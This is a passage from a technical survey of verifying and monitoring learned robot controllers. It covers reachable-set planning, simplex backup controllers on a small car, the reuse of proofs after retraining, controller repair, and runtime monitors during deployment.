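where $G$ is negative if the reachable set breaks a rule, such as staying out of a forbidden area, and $C$ is a fixed weight. The candidate with the lowest score wins. At the end, the program can adjust the winning plan to make its reachable set smaller.

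Suppose plan A has a cost of 10 but its reachable set extends 2 cm into the forbidden area, while plan B has a cost of 12 and its reachable set stays clear. If $C$ is 3 per centimetre, the scores are 16 and 12, and the planner chooses B. If $C$ is 0.5, the scores are 11 and 12, and it chooses A. The formula penalises unsafe plans but doesn't exclude them, so the planner can still choose one, particularly if all the candidates are unsafe.

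In the hardware test, a Kuka robot arm used a cylinder to push a T-shaped block to a goal while keeping the block out of a forbidden area. The planner produced about ten plans a second, or five with the final adjustment, so such calculations can keep up with a real robot, at least on this task. Shen and Chou describe the test as qualitative and report no success rate.

In simulations of block pushing and of a quadcopter flying around a spherical obstacle, planning with reachable sets succeeded about as often as ordinary planning when disturbances were small or absent, and more often when they were large. Large disturbances made ordinary planning with ordinarily trained networks much worse, especially for the quadcopter. In one failed block-pushing run, the ordinary planner moved the cylinder so close to the block that the two touched by accident, and the planner could not recover.

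The full method also used networks trained to produce small reachable sets. Shen and Chou tested these networks with ordinary planning, but did not test the new planner with ordinary networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner would help a team that can't retrain its existing network.

### A guarantee about a prediction

If the true start state lies within a given distance of the measured one, and the system moves exactly as the planner's network predicts, the planned actions are guaranteed to keep the system inside the computed sets until the end of the plan. The guarantee allows for uncertainty only in the start state, so the planner cannot account for a push halfway through until it computes the next plan.

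For the block, the network predicts five numbers: the T's position and angle, and the cylinder's position. Shen and Chou trained it on data from a two-dimensional physics simulator. The guarantee therefore does not cover differences between the network and the simulator, or between the simulator and a real block on a table. They suggest enlarging the sets by a statistical bound on the model's error, as Geng and colleagues did for the racing car's position estimates. They also list contact as an unsolved problem, because the motion changes abruptly when the cylinder touches the block.

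The planner's model of the quadcopter contains only its three position coordinates. A second network, the low-level controller, turns the planned velocity into thrust and rotation. DiffReach can also bound this controller together with the full flight equations, but the planner's own sets are computed on the assumption that the drone follows its plan as the position-only model predicts.

Longer plans would provide more warning, but they loosen the sets. At the standard duration, the sets for the quadcopter's low-level controller typically had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated spread. At five times that duration, 42% of the sets became infinite, and the typical ratio for the rest was 18.6. Splitting the ranges of the quadcopter's three rotation angles into a total of eight pieces reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the ratio for the rest to 6.2.

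Replanning ten times a second does not combine these short guarantees into a long one, because the planner doesn't require each plan to end in a state from which another safe plan exists. A robot can follow a series of plans that each pass the check and still reach a state from which no safe plan exists.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

In the ARCH navigation benchmark, training on sets cut CORA's proof time from minutes to seconds. Shen and Chou train their networks by minimising

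$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \log(1 + V),$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures prediction errors, $V$ is the total width of the reachable sets over all steps and state variables, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For a controller, a tracking error takes the place of the prediction error. DiffReach is differentiable, which means that it can calculate how a small change in each weight would change $V$, so the usual training algorithm can reduce both terms together. Training starts with predictions of a single step and gradually extends them, because long predictions by an untrained network produce such large sets that training becomes unstable.

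Each DiffReach pass takes much the same computation whether the resulting set is tight or loose, but tightening a loose set takes extra time. In one test, a basic pass took 2.1 ms and gave a volume of 92. Cutting the start set into eight pieces reduced the volume to 28 in 4.8 ms, and 20 rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced it to 18 but took 108 ms. A network that produces tight sets on the first pass may not need this extra work, and the time saved could determine whether the calculation meets its deadline.

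The penalty may make the controller less responsive. A controller that reacts sharply to small differences sends neighbouring states in different directions, which widens the set, so the penalty discourages sharp reactions even where the task needs them. In tests with 1,000 random start sets, Shen and Chou found that the penalty produced much smaller sets with only a slight loss of performance.

For a network that predicts motion, the penalty carries a different risk, which is that the predicted range may be too narrow. Suppose a real block turns 10 degrees further for every centimetre that the push is off-centre. If the position of the push is uncertain by half a centimetre, the angle is uncertain by 5 degrees. A network that has learned 6 degrees per centimetre would give an uncertainty of only 3 degrees, and the real block's angle could fall outside that range. The prediction error in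 the training formula counteracts this, but a large $\lambda$ could outweigh it.

Shen and Chou compared the size of the computed sets with the spread of simulated motion from 64 sampled starts in each set, and found that special training brought the two much closer. Similar sizes don't prove that the computed set contains the real states, although their plots of individual cases show close overlap.

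### A backup controller on a small car

A robot also needs a fallback when no safe plan is available. In 2022, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a backup controller on an F1/10 car, the type Ivanov and colleagues had used. Their paper, *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, uses the simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller, a backup and a rule for switching between them.

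The check takes the command the learned controller has just issued, assumes the car will hold it for one second, and uses the car's equations of motion to compute boxes containing every position the car could reach. If no box touches a wall or obstacle on a map, the learned controller keeps control of the car. Because the check does not analyse the controller itself, it works the same way for all four controllers, which ranged from a linear formula to a camera network with 1.6 million parameters.

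The car receives a new command every 50 ms, and the check may use 25 ms of this. The first pass divides the one second being checked into ten steps. If the program estimates that another pass will fit in the remaining time, it repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which takes about twice the time and gives tighter boxes. After the first pass, the program always has a complete result to fall back on, though it may be loose.

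The backup takes over when the program still predicts a collision after this refinement, but not when a calculation is late. It steers towards gaps between obstacles, and the learned controller regains control only after 25 periods (1.25 seconds) of safe commands.

On the car's small onboard computer, the check took 9 to 11 ms on average and exceeded its 25 ms budget in at most 0.07% of periods, which is still about one overrun every 70 seconds. With a 10 ms budget, it overran in up to 1.7% of periods. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network would have used too much of the onboard computer's capacity. A car that had to run everything itself would have less time for the check.

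This table shows how much of the time the backup was driving at 1 m/s. The physical track had no cones, and its figures are for the 25 ms budget.

| Learned controller | Simulation, no cones | Simulation, six cones | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, trained by imitation | 21% | 46% | 90% |
| Laser network, trained by imitation | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| Laser network, reinforcement learning | 89% | 87% | 90% |
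| Linear formula, reinforcement learning | 50% | 54% | 76% |

The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the backup did most of the driving, so the runs mainly tested the backup. Musau and colleagues attribute much of its use to the track, most of which was less than a metre wide, compared with at least 2 m in the simulator. At 1 m/s, a car that holds its steering for a second travels a metre, which is often enough to hit a wall near a bend. The real controller would have corrected its steering long before then. To allow for these corrections, the check would need a model of what the sensors measure along the way. Such a model was the most demanding part of the racing-car proofs, and it is unclear how to build one for the camera network.

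In simulation, the car crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs despite the backup. More than half of these crashes happened at 1.5 m/s with the two controllers trained by imitation, and those crashes disappeared when Musau and colleagues made the check look further ahead. At 1.5 m/s, a check that looks one second ahead covers 1.5 m. If a car on a slippery floor needs 1.8 m to stop and has no room to turn, the alarm comes too late for any backup to prevent a crash.

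Musau and colleagues did not verify their backup, and they acknowledge that the car can enter a state from which every path leads to a collision. A stricter rule, with braking as the backup, would prevent this. Before the car executes a learned command, the program must prove that the car can follow it for 50 ms and then brake to a standstill without hitting anything. If the proof succeeds in time, the program stores the braking manoeuvre and the car executes the command. Otherwise, the car brakes using the last stored manoeuvre. A stationary car can't hit a wall, so as long as the model is right and the obstacles don't move, these short proofs together rule out collisions in a run of any length. The rule is harder to apply to a walking robot, which can't stop in the middle of a step.

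Some designs also use the interventions to improve the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network while the system is running and can then return control to it. Its test cases include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. After retraining, a proof about the old network would no longer apply, but a check like that of Musau and colleagues still would, because it doesn't depend on the network.

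### One proof for all starts, or twenty checks a second

Ivanov and colleagues' fastest racing-car proof took 53 hours of processor time to cover 7 seconds of driving. Musau and colleagues' check takes about 10 ms to cover one second. The check is faster mainly because it has less to calculate. It starts from the car's measured state, whereas the proof had to cover a range of starting states. The command is a known number, so the check needs no equations for the network or the laser scanner. It also covers a much shorter time.

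The check must run every 50 ms, or 72,000 times per hour of driving, which takes about 12 minutes of processor time. After about 265 hours of driving, the checks have used as much processor time as the 53-hour proof. For a robot with many state variables, repeated checks can be the only feasible option, because each one covers only the robot's present state instead of every possible starting state.

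A proof covering all starting states is finished before the robot moves, so if it fails, the engineers can retrain the network or slow the robot down. When a check fails during driving, the car has a few milliseconds left and can only switch to the backup. The team also cannot tell beforehand how often this will happen. With one of the laser networks, the backup drove 5% of the time in simulation without cones and 86% of the time on the physical track. A robot that spends most of its time under a cautious backup may be safe but no longer do its job.

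The two approaches are also vulnerable to different errors. Musau and colleagues' check compares the car's estimated position with a map, so it could still catch a bad command caused by missing laser rays, a fault the racing-car proofs did not cover. But it would not stop the car from hitting a box left on the track after the map was made.

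## After deployment: keeping a test result valid when things change

A box left on a track is a small change compared with those a robot meets in daily use. One example is a wheeled robot with an arm that moves crates around a warehouse. Before it starts work, its developers prove that a model of it never hits a shelf, and a Bayesian search of 200 simulated runs finds no failure. Over the following months they retrain the controller on new recordings, the arm's joints wear, and the warehouse staff move the shelves.

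| Change | Effect on the proof | Effect on the Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | The reachable sets are out of date from the first command on. The equations, start set and specification still apply. | All 200 scores belong to the old closed loop. The settings remain useful as test cases. |
| Worn joints | The equations no longer describe the arm, unless the proof allowed for the wear. | The simulator still describes a new arm, so the sim-to-real gap has grown. |
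| Moved shelves | The forbidden states have changed. The reachable sets still apply if the controller doesn't sense the shelves. | Scores based on the distance to a shelf are wrong. Recorded paths can be scored again if the controller doesn't sense the shelves. |

Developers can prepare for some of these changes. If the proof covers arm overshoots of up to 2 cm, it still holds when wear increases the real overshoot from 0.5 to 1.5 cm. Developers can also include the overshoot as an environment parameter in the search. However, allowing for a wider range of overshoots makes the proof looser, and adding a parameter enlarges the space to search.

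Moving the shelves is harmless only if the controller's inputs don't depend on them. Nath and colleagues could reuse their stored boxes with a new map because their small tracking network receives no information about obstacles. If the warehouse robot steers by laser distances, moving a shelf changes the readings, and so changes the commands and the whole reachable set.

### A six-hour proof and a four-hour update

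Suppose the proof takes six hours on one computer and the developers finish a new controller every four hours. If each controller goes into service at once, the proof for the midnight version is ready at 6:00, two hours after the 4:00 version replaced it. Every later proof is late too, so the robot never runs a controller that already has a proof. A second computer would let the developers verify every version, but each result would still arrive two hours after that version was replaced.

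The developers can instead hold back each version until its proof is complete. With two computers, the robot then runs a verified controller that is always at least six hours old. With one computer, they have to skip every third version. The delay does little harm if the updates are small improvements. If an update corrects a dangerous fault, the robot must either stand still for six hours or keep running the faulty version.

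Dividing the proof among many processors shortens the delay. Forty processors could finish the 40 pieces of Ivanov and colleagues' fastest racing-car proof in about 80 minutes if the pieces took equally long. The search of 200 one-minute runs takes just under four hours, so it would only just fit between updates.

Mitra (2021), in *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software*, asks how fast developers can repeat this cycle of changing, verifying and fixing. He gives an example from ordinary software, where the tool Infer checks each code change to some phone apps in about 10 to 15 minutes. A programmer's change usually affects only a few functions, so a tool can skip the rest. Retraining can change every weight in a network, which makes it less clear which parts of an old proof still hold.

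### When an old proof carries over

A tool that bounds a network layer by layer, as in the cruise control proof, can store the box it computes for each layer. The last box must lie within the safe outputs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which these stored boxes remain valid.

Sometimes the network stays the same but has to accept a wider range of inputs. In one of their examples, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed three neurons, which feed a fourth:

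$$n_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - 2x_2),\quad n_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - 2x_1),\quad n_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2),$$

$$n_4 = \max(0,\ 2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3).$$

The old proof stored a range of 0 to 12 for $n_4$. If both inputs can now go up to 1.1, the same calculation gives 0 to 12.4, which exceeds the stored range. But that calculation assumes that $n_1$ and $n_2$ can both reach their maximum of 3.1 at once, although $n_1$ needs a low $x_2$ and $n_2$ needs a high one. An exact calculation for these two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, which is within the stored range, so the rest of the old proof still applies, however many layers follow.

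A Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change, provides a shortcut that avoids new calculations inside the network. In another of their examples, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8 and the safe range is −10 to 10. Each of two inputs may now go 0.01 beyond its old limits, so any new input is less than 0.02 from an old one. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the output changes by less than 2 and stays between −1 and 10. If the inputs could go 0.02 beyond their limits, the upper bound on the output would rise to 10.8, and the shortcut could not prove the network safe even if it were.

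After retraining, the tool checks whether each new layer still sends everything in the old box before it into the old box after it. If every layer passes, the old boxes prove the new network safe. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one layer's outputs no longer fit, the tool enlarges the box after that layer and continues through the following layers until a layer's outputs fit inside an old box again. In the worst case this never happens, and the tool has to verify the whole network from scratch.

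Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car with a camera. The car's network turns each image into a number that sets the next point to steer towards. They retrained the network four times in small steps and compared how long each new check took with the time for a full proof. Checking a wider range of inputs took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. After retraining, the check took 4% to 9% in three cases and 38% in the fourth, where the original proof had been quick. These figures count only the time taken by the slowest of the parallel checks. At the rates measured after retraining, renewing a six-hour proof would take between 15 minutes and two and a quarter hours, which is fast enough for an update every four hours.

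However, the retraining made unusually small changes to the network. Cheng and Yan kept the image-processing layers fixed and verified only the layers after them. Their proofs show that the output number stays within its permitted range, but not that the car stays in its lane.

Other methods reuse a verifier's earlier division of the problem into cases. Many verifiers split a hard question into cases, such as "neuron 7 is on" and "neuron 7 is off", and keep splitting until each case is easy to settle. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the proof for an updated network from a modified version of the old tree of cases, and gives priority to the splits that were effective before. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one. If the old tree ends in 1,000 cases, the verifier first tried and failed to settle 999 broader ones. Starting from the final cases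 can skip those 999 and roughly halve the work, provided that the same cases are still enough for the new network.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations that the verifier has ruled out, such as "neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off", and reuse them in later checks. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But a combination stays ruled out only if the network is unchanged and the new check adds no inputs or forbidden outputs. The method therefore doesn't help after retraining. It also doesn't help when a team narrows the range of inputs after a successful proof, because that proof already covers the narrower range. It is useful when a first attempt has failed or run out of time and the team splits the inputs into smaller pieces.

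All three methods deal with a single pass through a network. The layer-by-layer idea could in principle extend to a closed loop. Suppose the old proof stored the possible sensor readings and the range of possible commands for each of its 50 rounds. If the new network's commands for those readings stay within the stored range in every round, the old reachable sets also contain every motion of the new closed loop, and the tool doesn't have to recompute the physics. This could save a lot of time, since modelling the car and its LiDAR took up most of the running time in the racing-car proofs. But the stored ranges need some slack to accommodate a new network, which makes the original proof's bounds looser. A tool that tracks how each command depends on the state would have to compare formulas instead of ranges.

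### Repairing a controller instead of retraining it

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) reuse part of a closed-loop proof in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their program, ReachECO, changes a controller only where a proof fails. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and issue one fixed command in each. Developers can train such a controller much like an ordinary neural network, but the result is equivalent to a logic circuit.

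ReachECO computes the reachable set step by step until part of it overlaps the forbidden states. This overlap may be a false alarm, but the program treats it as a failure that needs repair. It tries other commands at the last step before the overlap. If none helps, it goes back another step and looks for a command that lets the robot stay safe for one step longer.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 6 m/s, its controller issues a command every second, and braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s each second. The car then needs 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 m to stop. The original controller does nothing at 12 m or 6 m from the wall, so the car crashes. Braking at 6 m would be too late, so ReachECO goes back a step and changes the command at 12 m, where braking stops the car with 3 m to spare.

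Two repairs can require different commands in the same cell, so a separate solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The program then resumes the proof from the earliest step that a change could affect and keeps the sets computed before that step. If the program finishes, the proof covers the repaired controller. It returns "unknown" if it finds no repair that works from the start set.

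| Simulated task | Controllers repaired and proved | Time, including the proof | Extent of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 s on average | 13% of commands |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

In the cruise control task, Kresse and colleagues also gave the program the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The program then took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the commands. Retraining the same type of controller on the failures, also with this set supplied, took 25 seconds, including the proof, and changed 97% of the commands.

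No tool has proved the ARCH docking benchmark. Kresse and colleagues' docking proof used a larger start set than the competition and continued until the spacecraft docks, which took more than 850 steps. But they trained their own cell-based controllers, so the competition's network remains unproved. Before the repair, one of their three controllers had failed in 24% of sampled runs from the start set.

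The car with two obstacles had passed 1,000 random runs, but its proof failed at the third step. Some of the 39 changed cells are in regions the sampled runs almost never reached. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether changing those cells prevents a rare crash or only removes a false alarm.

A local repair also lets a tester keep every recorded simulation run that never entered a changed cell, because the controller issues the same commands as before in unchanged cells. The tester needs to repeat only the other runs.

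To use the method on the warehouse robot, the developers would have to use a cell-based controller from the start. All the tests used equations with few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues tailored the calculation of the reachable sets to each task. The saving also disappears when the joints wear, because wear changes the robot's equations and therefore the reachable set from the first step on.

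### Searches that have to continue

As a physical robot wears, the old scores of a Bayesian search gradually lose their value. Time-varying Bayesian optimisation can reduce their weight by multiplying the kernel by a factor that shrinks with the time between two runs:

$$k\big((w,t),(w',t')\big) = k(w,w')\,\lambda^{|t-t'|}.$$

Here $w$ stands for the environment parameters and $t$ for the day of the run. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the correlation between two runs under the same conditions falls by 1% for each day between them. If a noise-free run scored 0.8, the model's prediction for the same conditions $a$ days later is $0.8\lambda^a$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\lambda^{2a}}$.

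| Days since the run | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.75 |

After a week, the lower bound has almost reached zero, so the tester has to repeat the run to remain confident that the robot is safe under these conditions. With 200 such conditions, 15-second runs and three-minute resets, repeating every run takes nearly 11 hours a week for as long as the robot is in use. If the robot changes twice as fast, testing takes about 22 hours a week. Each run also provides information about similar conditions, which reduces the number of runs needed, but no number of runs can keep the tester confident permanently.

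The value of $\lambda$ is an assumption about how fast the robot changes. If a collision bends the arm overnight, a model set for 1% a day will still greatly understate the uncertainty. Stenger and colleagues describe another method for when the rate of change is unknown, which is to delete old runs when they reach a certain age or when new results show that something has changed. They report that modelling time explicitly can work better if there is reliable knowledge about the changes.

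Holzapfel and colleagues tuned the position controller of a quadcopter while its dynamics changed. Their program adapts when it detects a change and combines this with a safe search. König and colleagues used a model with time as an input to tune a simulated rotating drive whose damping drifted steadily.

Both examples concern tuning. Tuning is easier to combine with normal work than a search for failures is, because a robot produces scores for its current settings while it does its job. A failure search needs runs under the worst conditions, so somebody has to take the warehouse robot out of service and create those conditions.

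### What a runtime monitor can do cheaply

A runtime monitor needs no special test runs, because it checks the robot's conditions during normal operation. It can also check the assumptions behind an old result. If the proof for the warehouse robot assumes an overshoot of at most 2 cm, a monitor can measure the overshoot after each movement and warn the team when it reaches 1.8 cm, because the proof no longer applies above 2 cm. This check takes almost no computation.

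Cheng and Yan used such a monitor on their small car. They recorded the highest and lowest value of each input to the verified layers and added a margin. While the car drove round the track, the monitor compared the current values with these limits, which takes two comparisons per value. Whenever an image produced a value outside the limits, they widened the limits and used the new ones in the next proof. They report no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

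A monitor that only checks whether each reading is within its normal range may miss a fault such as the racing car's missing laser rays. A missing ray reads 5 m, but many working rays also read 5 m at some point in normal driving, when they point down an empty corridor.

Musau and colleagues' check instead predicts collisions one second ahead, and many of its interventions on the physical car were probably unnecessary. Predicting further ahead would give the backup more time to act, but the predicted set would be larger and would cause more false alarms.

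Even a very low false alarm rate can stop the robot often. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, a monitor that checks 20 times a second stops the robot unnecessarily about every 83 minutes. If a real violation threatens once in 1,000 hours, there are 720 false alarms for each real one, and the warehouse staff may well start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

The detection rate is harder to measure because real failures are rare, but a tester can replay counterexamples from an earlier search in the simulator with the monitor switched on. If the monitor warns in time in 50 out of 50 distinct failures, the $3/N$ rule gives a detection rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to failures like the ones the search found.

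A monitor cannot find a failure before the robot meets the conditions that cause it. Suppose the warehouse opens a new aisle with a glossy floor that causes false readings in the laser scanner. A search in a simulator that models reflections could reveal the problem a week before the aisle opens, while the team still has time to retrain the controller or cover the floor. The monitor can give its first warning only once the robot is in the aisle, carrying a crate. To stop safely, the robot then needs enough warning time and a backup that still works with the same faulty readings.

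### Plans for combining the methods

Two publications propose using the methods together throughout a robot's life. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on discussions at an AI conference. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the safety and security of robots and suggest research directions. They want developers of high-risk systems to treat deployment as "the beginning of continuous assurance". Neither publication tests its proposals in an experiment, but there is already evidence for some parts of them.

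Zheng and colleagues first suggest that language models could turn written requirements into test scenarios, with fixed rules to remove physically impossible ones. Testers would then measure coverage by the objects, positions and interactions they have tried, instead of counting runs. Searching for failures in simulation is well established, as the ARCH competitions show. Generating scenarios automatically is less mature, and Zheng and colleagues warn that language models often invent unrealistic scenes that a person has to check.

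They also propose compositional verification, which proves each part of a robot separately under stated assumptions about the others. Suppose a team has shown that the warehouse robot's camera system locates shelves to within 5 cm, and has proved that the controller avoids shelves whenever the error is at most 5 cm. The team then has to renew only the controller proof after retraining the controller, and only the camera result after replacing the camera. Ivanov and colleagues demonstrated the principle in simulation by verifying track segments separately, although this divides the route instead of the robot. Extending the approach to robots that interpret scenes with large models is still a plan, and it requires a precise description of what each part passes to the next.

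Both groups want monitors that check whether the robot is still operating under the conditions assumed in earlier tests. When it isn't, Feng and colleagues suggest that the robot slow down, ask for clarification, ignore a suspicious sensor, switch to a more cautious controller or stop. Backup controllers have worked on physical robots, for example in Musau and colleagues' tests. Deciding which response is safe is much harder, because even stopping can be dangerous if the robot is holding a heavy crate over somebody's foot.

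The most ambitious proposal is to use what monitors detect to revise the tests and proofs. Cheng and Yan did this on a small scale, using the values that triggered their monitor to define the range for the next proof. Their experiment involved one car on one track, and the proof covered only part of the network. For the warehouse robot, an unexpected laser reading would have to lead to a better sensor model, a new search and a new closed-loop proof, all before the next update.

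Feng and colleagues extend the plan to whole fleets. They recommend releasing an update in stages and being able to return to the previous version. A staged release would also give a slow proof time to finish. A hundred robots with the same controller can share one proof, but their joints wear at different rates. The shared proof must therefore allow for the wear on the most worn robot in the fleet, and each robot needs its own measurements to show that its wear is still within that limit.
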